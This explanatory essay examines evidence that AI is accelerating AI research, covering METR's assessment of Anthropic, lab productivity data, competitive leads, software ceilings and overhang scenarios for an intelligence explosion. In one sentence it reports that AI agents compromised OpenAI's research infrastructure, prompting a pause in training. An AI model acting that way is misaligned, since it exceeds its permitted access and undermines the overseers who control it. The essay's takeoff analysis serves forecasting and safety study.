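METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

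METR measured Anthropic's progress using AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on a factor of about 2 but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

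METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Outsiders can assess the 80% estimate much less easily than the 1.9 figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

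According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

Whether the true factor is just below or just above 2 matters to Anthropic, because its safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private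 version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a November securities filing, Anthropic said only that the company "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

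### Which parts of research have become faster?

The most visible speedup is in writing code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the argument.

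The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 members of its research teams. It was the median estimate of how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they could have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter interpretation, under which a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and have all its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay says it is very unlikely that AI was that useful.

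In a METR (2026) survey published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from using AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. They may have overestimated both, but the difference suggests that some of the extra output is worth little.

AI has improved most at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results are evidence that models have improved quickly relative to people. Anthropic could not expect the same speedups in its own training runs, because the result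 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions from early 2026 when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, chosen because the person's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

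So the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. If a project contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the model's suggestion would win about 42% of the time, so replacing the person throughout would probably make the project worse. A model that can recognise some detours could still prevent many wasted experiments if researchers consult it and make the final decisions themselves.

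Anthropic has also let AI agents run an entire project, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Sceptics expect this kind of problem when AI researchers can test their ideas only on small models.

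OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar change. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth.

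OpenAI measured how long agents ran, which isn't the same as how much useful work they did. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' work. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more compute.

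Coding-agent use at OpenAI can't keep growing at its recent pace. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates that pace from what the usage would cost at public prices. The estimate fits OpenAI's July statement that the share of research compute going to its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, or doubled about every 27 days. Another year of monthly doublings would multiply use by about 4,000, but long before then, agents would take up so much compute that OpenAI would have too little left for the experiments they propose.

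Some evidence already suggests that labs have more experiments than chips to run them on. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the computing capacity assigned to models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Anthropic also reports that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. Neither case contradicts METR's finding on bottlenecks, because a lab can speed up even if a shortage of chips keeps it slower than it could otherwise be.

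### How fast would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. METR found that growth in training compute hadn't accelerated, so Cotra infers that better methods must account for the entire increase. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold, doubling the overall rate requires efficiency to improve about 3.3 times as fast as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3.

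To allow for experiments, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that either can partly replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current gain at perhaps tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

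This tenfold gain is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate work and need coordinating.

Each step depends on METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. If the true factor is 1.4 rather than 2, better methods have to arrive only about 1.9 times as fast, and researchers need to be about 3.6 times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That productivity figure is close to the fourfold gain they reported in March.

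If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.7, the value from American manufacturing, and the two have equal weights, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 26 times the labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace. So if METR's main estimate is right, either experiment compute is easier to replace than the most pessimistic sceptics think, or AI has become much better at getting useful results from each experiment. We can't infer from METR's estimate how the lab would perform with a hundred times the labour, where estimates of a speed limit differ most.

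### Other explanations for the acceleration

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that part of the acceleration comes from one unusually large model, Mythos Preview, which reportedly belongs to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If Anthropic gave it more training compute than usual, later models might return to a slower pace of improvement. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its own tests than to Epoch AI's, which would raise their scores on Anthropic's version of the index. But METR suggested that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models, so people who have looked at the scores disagree about whether they are too high or too low.

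Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds it reasonable to infer the jump from the released models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building its own successors.) With the latest unreleased models, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The two explanations can also be combined. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a steeper trend, fitted the scores well. With this fit, the new trend is 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if the change begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. Some delay seems likely, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and then to get their discoveries into a training run.

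| Reading of the scores | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Estimate before the latest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay's jump plus a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| The same, with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 and 2.9 |

All these figures are above 1, so Anthropic probably sped up, but they don't show why. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Anthropic may also have improved its smaller models by training them on Mythos's output. Dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached METR's factor of 2 only recently.

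In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responds to METR's findings with a more direct challenge, comparing labs on the public version of the index. OpenAI's scores had also begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI and got the same one-time benefit.

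This fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025. But METR saw separate internal data on the main stages of training, including reinforcement learning, the stage that produces reasoning models. It could therefore judge better than outsiders whether a delayed change in training was the whole explanation, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. That is a reason to take METR's conclusion seriously, though outsiders can't confirm it without the redacted evidence.

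Future scores should help to separate the explanations. A new training method should raise the pace once, after which scores would follow a straight line until the method's gains ran out. If AI is speeding up research and each new model helps more than the last, the line should keep getting steeper. The estimate rose when METR included the latest unreleased models, which is slight evidence for the second pattern, but it rests on very few models with wide margins of error.

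METR's result is consistent with Lambert's view that AI improves AI without a fast takeoff, because a lab can permanently double its pace without accelerating further. Scores on dprkay's version of the graph have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If researchers became ten times as productive over those 29 points, as Cotra's estimate might suggest, each point raised productivity by about 8%, which is below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for a self-sustaining loop. But the gain from the latest few points could be higher, and Cotra thinks the acceleration could soon compound very rapidly.

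The pace has surprised people who study it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A faster pace needn't conflict with METR's July experiment, in which AI agents soon ran out of improvements, because the experiment used one generation of models. Anthropic introduced several generations over the period METR studied, and each may have found improvements the previous one missed.

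### Has the lead grown?

As AI progress has sped up, the lead has changed hands, and so far no lab has pulled away. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI sped up in 2024 and passed its rivals, and for a while the trend for the industry's best models was practically the same as OpenAI's own. Anthropic then sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and took the lead. It had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab accelerated, so it was again the faster of the two once both had roughly doubled their pace.

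OpenAI's lead didn't keep growing after 2024, although Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute in 2025. The lead should have kept growing if OpenAI's progress had made its further progress faster and its methods had stayed private. This is evidence that more chips don't guarantee the lead and that a trailing lab can catch up through better methods. The evidence is limited because the labs' compute has changed since then, and OpenAI's early lead came before AI could do much of the research. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure.

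Acceleration has nevertheless made a given time lead more valuable. The trend has gone from about 15 points a year to 29, which is 1.9 times as fast. On the public index, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, a three-month lead used to mean about 1.8 times the rival's effective compute and now means about 3 times the rival's. Part of that advantage comes from growth in chips rather than better software.

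A small difference in pace would take time to matter. Suppose two labs start level, and one gains 29 points a year while the other gains 26. After a year, the faster lab is three points ahead, equivalent to about 1.6 times its rival's effective compute or six weeks of the rival's progress. The time lead keeps growing as long as one lab stays faster, unlike in the two-lab model, where both labs follow the same curve. But one good model from the slower lab could erase a three-point lead.

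Unreleased models make the gap hard to measure. METR's figures for Anthropic include several of them, while nostalgebraist compared publicly available models. Comparing METR's latest scores for Anthropic with OpenAI's public ones would exaggerate Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI also has unreleased models. If a lab that improves by 29 points a year withholds its best model for three months, outsiders will underestimate it by about seven points, more than twice the gap in the example above.

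The tests are also becoming less informative. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum, which can make two labs look closer than they are. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

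## How far can software improve on fixed hardware?

If one lab pulls ahead, its lead can keep growing only while its software keeps improving. Once it reaches the ceiling on what software can achieve with its chips, a rival with the same chips catches up. This assumes that both labs have the same ceiling. If the leader owns training data that nobody else can get, its rivals may stop improving at a lower level, and part of the gap becomes permanent. The leader may also have used its advantage before anyone catches up, so it matters how large the gap gets and how long it lasts.

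### Ceilings on parts and ceilings on the whole

Some limits apply to a single piece of software, such as a kernel, which is a short program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation. A kernel that already runs at half the chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

No one knows how far most parts of a training run can be improved, so a lab can learn that the gains are running out only by searching for more. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week search in which two AI coding agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They could change only the optimiser and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. Optimisers may be close to their limit on this task, or the agents may just have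 been unable to find the next improvement.

People have kept finding improvements when they could change more of the program. METR (2026) counted 77 successive records, by 36 contributors, in a related contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. This history covers less than two years and leaves out every idea that failed.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), lists several other ceilings that apply to the whole system. Even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same chips. The available training data may lack things that people never write down. An AI might also get stuck earlier because of some weakness in the system it started from. And a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world and would fail to predict chaotic events.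 These ceilings lie at different heights, so a rival with a different design could overtake a leader that had reached the limit of neural networks.

### Why gains come in spurts

Cunningham and colleagues derive their short-lived growth spurts from a model with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall algorithmic efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Since 1/A is the compute needed for a given result, the formula adds the compute that each process needs. If the two start out equal and AI can improve only the second, the first doubling of A₂ raises overall efficiency by 33%, the next by 20%, then 11%, then 6%, and the total gain never reaches twofold. More generally, if the process AI can improve initially uses a share s of the compute, the limit on the total gain is 1/(1 − s), which is tenfold for a share of 90%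 and a hundredfold for 99%.

An observer who saw only the first few months of such a spurt could easily mistake them for the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

Another spurt begins if AI learns to improve the neglected part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with speeding up finished models than with designing new architectures. If labs automate different parts first, the lead could pass from one lab to another between spurts.

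Some improvements multiply instead. A faster kernel makes each operation quicker, while a better learning method reduces the number of operations, so a twofold gain in one and a tenfold gain in the other make training twenty times as fast. The strict limit applies only where the total time or compute is the sum of separate parts. METR considers it an open question how faster pretraining would combine with the rest of AI research, and without an answer nobody can say how long a spurt at a real lab would last.

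### What can a model learn from the data it has?

The supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers spend on pretraining has grown about fourfold a year. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how well it predicted text outside its training data.

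With standard settings, more compute eventually made the models worse. Those that had too many parameters, or that read the text too many times, began to memorise it. Kim and colleagues fixed this by greatly strengthening weight decay, a training rule that keeps parameters small. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models were then always better, and their prediction error closely followed

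error = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The first term vanishes as N grows, so an infinitely large model trained in this way would still have an error of 3.43.

That figure was a limit of the method rather than of the text. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered it to 3.34, and choosing settings to suit the averaging lowered it to 3.27. Also making each model larger lowered the limit further, to a level that the standard method would have needed about five times as much text to match.

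These gains use a lot of compute, so they help less if a lab can't buy more chips. Some of the benefit can be kept in a model that takes less compute to run, though. Kim and colleagues trained a single small model on the output of eight, and it retained 83% of the improvement from averaging them. Their text collection was tiny by frontier labs' standards, and the claim that the savings persist at larger scale is an extrapolation. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat today's data limits as permanent. It also means that a lab with more chips can learn more from the same text than a lab with fewer.

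### Comparing AI training with a human lifetime

Nobody can calculate how efficient the best possible learning algorithm would be. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought therefore started from the human brain, a very good learner that already exists. They estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times. They called the work a rough research note and treated hardware limits as a separate calculation.

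They start from an estimate that a human brain uses about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime, or about 30 years at 10^15 operations a second. They assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, if the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 is as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation on a chip is as useful as one in a brain, human learning is 100,000 times as efficient as training GPT-6.

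In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden revised the estimate for Forethought. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all of a lab's research would take 10^28 operations, 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and allowed for a range of 100 to a million times. They then guessed how much better than the brain an AI could be at learning.

| Reason a learner could beat the brain | Possible gain in efficiency |
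|---|---|
| The brain sees too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| People spend little of their time on relevant learning | 3 to 10 times |
| Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300 times |
| Biology restricts how the brain can work | 3 to 100 times |
| Some people learn far better than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
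| AIs could share thoughts directly instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extreme and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the high estimate to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated lab.

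### Is the brain a good yardstick?

The largest entry in the table depends on a doubtful analogy between the brain and an AI model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. By that standard it is badly undertrained, and a direct calculation gives a loss of efficiency of 4.5 orders of magnitude. But one piece a second is an arbitrary count, given how much the brain receives from the eyes and ears, and the brain may not follow the Chinchilla rule, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge.

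The figure of 10^24 operations also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to develop, and an AI lab may have to use compute to find something equivalent. But the human genome holds only about 10^9 bits, which limits how much this can explain. That is too little to store a library's worth of knowledge, though it might be enough to encode a very good way of learning.

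It's also hard to compare a brain's operations with a chip's. The brain's hardware and its learning methods evolved together, but a lab in a software explosion has to use the chips it already owns. Some algorithms might be efficient in a brain and slow on a chip that takes a long time to fetch data from memory.

Past gains are another reason for doubt. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and Epoch AI did not find a much larger gain over any period. Even the 700-fold figure for 2019 to 2026 is less than three orders of magnitude. However, these figures measure how much less compute a lab needs to reproduce an old ability. Davidson and Houlden estimated how much more ability a lab could get from the same compute, where there is probably more room for improvement. For example, the compute needed to do a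 child's arithmetic can fall only so far, but a given computer may be nowhere near the limit of how good a mathematician it could become.

The most serious objection for a lab with fixed chips is that many past methods helped only at larger scale. In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case of an algorithmic overhang, capability stops rising at T², where T is training compute, however good the algorithms become. Two labs with equal chips would then reach the same capability, perhaps long before they approached any limit derived from the brain. A lab that expected no more chips would have good reason to look for methods suited to small training runs, but nobody has shown that such methods could provide even six orders of magnitude of improvement.

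### Simulating the climb

Davidson and Houlden simulated a software explosion using their estimate of the ceiling. The simulation begins when a lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and compute stays fixed from then on. The outcome depends mainly on three numbers: how much faster progress becomes at the start, the returns to software research (r), and the distance to the ceiling.

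Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial speed-up. A survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers considered each source of improvement separately, the figure was 28. A simple growth model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements. They gave r a median of 1.2.

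Each time software doubles in the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount set so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. Davidson and Houlden warn that this pattern could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or they might collapse much sooner because further progress needs very large experiments.

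They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. Software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18% (they round these to 60% and 20%). A "year of progress" means the recent yearly gain from chips and software together, which is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, so three years means a thousandfold rise. In 41% of runs, the three years of progress took four months or less.

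Two variants gave similar results for three years of progress. One allowed for the time needed to train each new model, which barely changed the results. In the other, AI took over research gradually, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to the more generous values they used for r and the ceiling in that variant.

### How much do the guesses matter?

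Readers objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs could justify. One asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Another said that a calculation is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so guessing the outcome directly might be just as good.

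Davidson agreed that the figure for learning algorithms, which stood in for every improvement nobody had thought of, was especially poorly grounded. Davidson had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, so the real uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulated range. But Davidson defended writing the model down, because it is only a few lines long and anyone who dislikes an input can change it and see how the result changes.

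In reply to another reader, Davidson raised the upper limit on improvement beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The estimated chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%.

The more modest result doesn't depend much on how high the ceiling is, because three years of progress takes only three orders of magnitude and every ceiling in the simulation is at least six away. But that minimum is a guess. If a fixed stock of chips allowed only two more orders of magnitude, no run could reach three years of progress. Davidson also acknowledged that one of the model's biggest weaknesses is that it doesn't deal carefully with where AI would get its training data.

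### What a ceiling does to a three-month lead

The same equations show how a lead grows and shrinks under a ceiling. In this example, two labs have equal chips, but one automates its research three months before the other. Every input is set to its median, which puts the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. Before automation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months, as Davidson and Houlden assumed.

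| Months since the leader automated | Leader's efficiency gain | Leader's advantage over its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 23 times | 23 times |
| 6 | about 700 times | 30 times |
| 12 | about 60,000 times | 6 times |
| 18 | about 500,000 times | 2.3 times |
| 24 | about 1.4 million times | 1.6 times |

The leader's advantage peaks after about six months and has mostly gone within eighteen. After two years, the leader's software is still about 70,000 times less efficient than the ceiling allows. The rival catches up because diminishing returns slow the leader long before either lab runs out of possible improvements.

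With these inputs, the height of the ceiling has little effect on the leader's maximum advantage. That advantage is about 21 times with a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away and about 45 times with one 16 orders away. The ceiling matters much more if returns are high. With r at 2.4, the leader gets close to the ceiling within about four months, when its rival has been automated for only one month. Its advantage then reaches about 20,000 times under the low ceiling and several hundred million times under the median one.

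Advantages that large would require efficiency to double in less than a day, which probably isn't realistic. Ord points out that every turn of the software loop takes some minimum amount of time. An AI can rewrite the program that organises its own work in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and a lab can shorten that only so far. At that limit, growth settles at a steady rate and a three-month lead stops becoming more valuable. If each new generation doubled efficiency and took at least a week, a three-month lead could never give a lab more than about 8,000 times its rival's effective compute.

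## What happens when one breakthrough meets a large stock of chips?

The growth curves have been smooth so far, but a single discovery could almost immediately change what a lab's existing chips can do. A compute overhang exists when labs have more chips than a new method needs, so capability jumps when someone finds the method, which favours the lab that makes the discovery. In an algorithmic overhang, the methods are already known but need more compute than is available, so the lab that gets the chips first has the advantage.

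### Late software and plentiful chips

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined an argument then popular among AI forecasters that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because computers would exceed the brain's processing power within several decades and the necessary software would follow within two more. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) gave reasons to doubt that the software would follow so quickly. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as much. Progress seemed to depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another.

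The change will then be more sudden if more hardware is available when the software arrives. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much of it as its developers can afford, leaving little for further copies. AI can then grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps getting cheaper long after it is good enough. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the right program arrives twenty years after the hardware is good enough. The money that would have paid for running one copy will then pay for about a thousand. Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would start gradually and a late one would be very sharp.

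Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the software-limited case a "computing overhang" and imagined AIs spreading across existing hardware until they outnumbered people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the first powerful AI is very expensive and so stays rare for a while.

Today's labs don't fit either case well. They train their best models at close to the limit of what they can afford, as in the hardware-limited case. But if the chips that train a model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, as Forethought estimated, AI researchers could arrive in large numbers even if hardware had been the obstacle.

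This also weakens an old argument for building AI quickly. Some people worried about AI had hoped that no single breakthrough could release thousands of fast copies if the smartest systems always needed nearly all the world's computing hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects racing ahead as suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems.

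Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats hardware as one of several things that could make progress suddenly easier. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives Bostrom's equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance could be very low if one last insight arrives when everything else is ready, or if a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. Buying hardware would help a small, unknown project more than a frontier lab, because increasing OpenAI's 2026 compute budget a hundredfold would cost about $5 trillion a year.

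In the discussion below the guide, one commenter doubted that any overhang would remain by the time AI reached the human level, because developers would surely have used cheap hardware to make up for poor software long before then. Another suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use the extra resources until a new algorithm made it possible, but conceded that the algorithm's sudden arrival would then need its own explanation.

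The objection is good if the overhang means idle chips, since frontier labs have few of those. But a new method can also increase the output of chips already in use.

### From 100,000 researchers to a million

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 AI researchers and finds a way to run each of them on a tenth of the compute. It can then run a million on the same chips. Research speeds up by less than ten times, because the copies duplicate one another's work and compete for the compute to run experiments. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the pace rises about fourfold. If the shortage of experiment compute is the main constraint, with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, it rises about 2.4-fold.

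A rival with the same chips gets the same boost as soon as it learns the method, so the leader's gain depends on how long it keeps the method secret. Suppose the labs start level, their algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the method makes research four times as fast. In three months of secrecy, the leader does a year's worth of research at the old pace, while the rival does three months' worth. Not counting the gain from the method itself, the leader's algorithms are then about 2.3 times as efficient as the rival's. Once the rival also works four times as fast, it needs a little over two months to do the research it missed.

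The leader's advantage is only about 15% if the method leaks after two weeks, but 27-fold if it stays secret for a year. The 27-fold figure is too high if ideas get harder to find along the way. How quickly a rival can adopt the method also depends on what kind it is. A rival might install a more efficient way of running existing models within days, but a method that requires a new training run could take months.

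### When better algorithms have to wait for chips

In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of a lab's algorithms and T is its training compute, so a lab gains nothing from raising A above T. Suppose one lab has a training compute of 100 and another has 500, in arbitrary units, and both learn of a breakthrough that raises A from 50 to 500.

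| | Capability with T = 100 | Capability with T = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough (A = 50) | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| After the breakthrough (A = 500) | 10,000 | 250,000 |

The smaller lab had a modest compute overhang, with twice the compute that its old algorithms could use. The breakthrough lets it use all of that compute, which doubles its capability. This leaves an algorithmic overhang, because the lab needs more compute to get the remaining fivefold improvement. The larger lab gets the full tenfold gain, so its advantage grows from 5-fold to 25-fold. This happens even if the smaller lab made the discovery, as long as the larger one learns of it.

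As long as A exceeds T, capability equals T², so doubling training compute quadruples capability. This gives a lab a strong reason to put more of its chips into one training run. In 2024, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final runs. A lab with that split could raise T fivefold without new chips by giving up about half of its other research. The smaller lab in the example would then reach 250,000 too, but its larger rival could also concentrate its chips.

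Real methods probably don't follow this formula exactly, though some gains do grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues also imagine a world in which everyone knows which architectures lead to superintelligence but nobody has enough compute to use them efficiently. They suggest that we don't live in that world partly because labs short of compute have no incentive to look for such methods and couldn't confirm that they work.

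A very large algorithmic overhang therefore seems unlikely to build up through ordinary research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better, so a lab that tested it only on small models would throw it away. A lab with many AI researchers might still accumulate thousands of promising ideas that it can't test. When new chips arrived, it would have many ideas to try but wouldn't know in advance which were good.

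### Have single ideas caused sudden jumps?

Technology sometimes advances in large jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress on the earlier trend at once. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A thousand years of earlier progress had taken explosives from about half the power of TNT to twice that of TNT. Such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in a trend. That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

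Neither of the two AI trends in the collection contained a large jump. AlexNet, a neural network famous for labelling images well, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. Grace acknowledges that two trends are a small sample.

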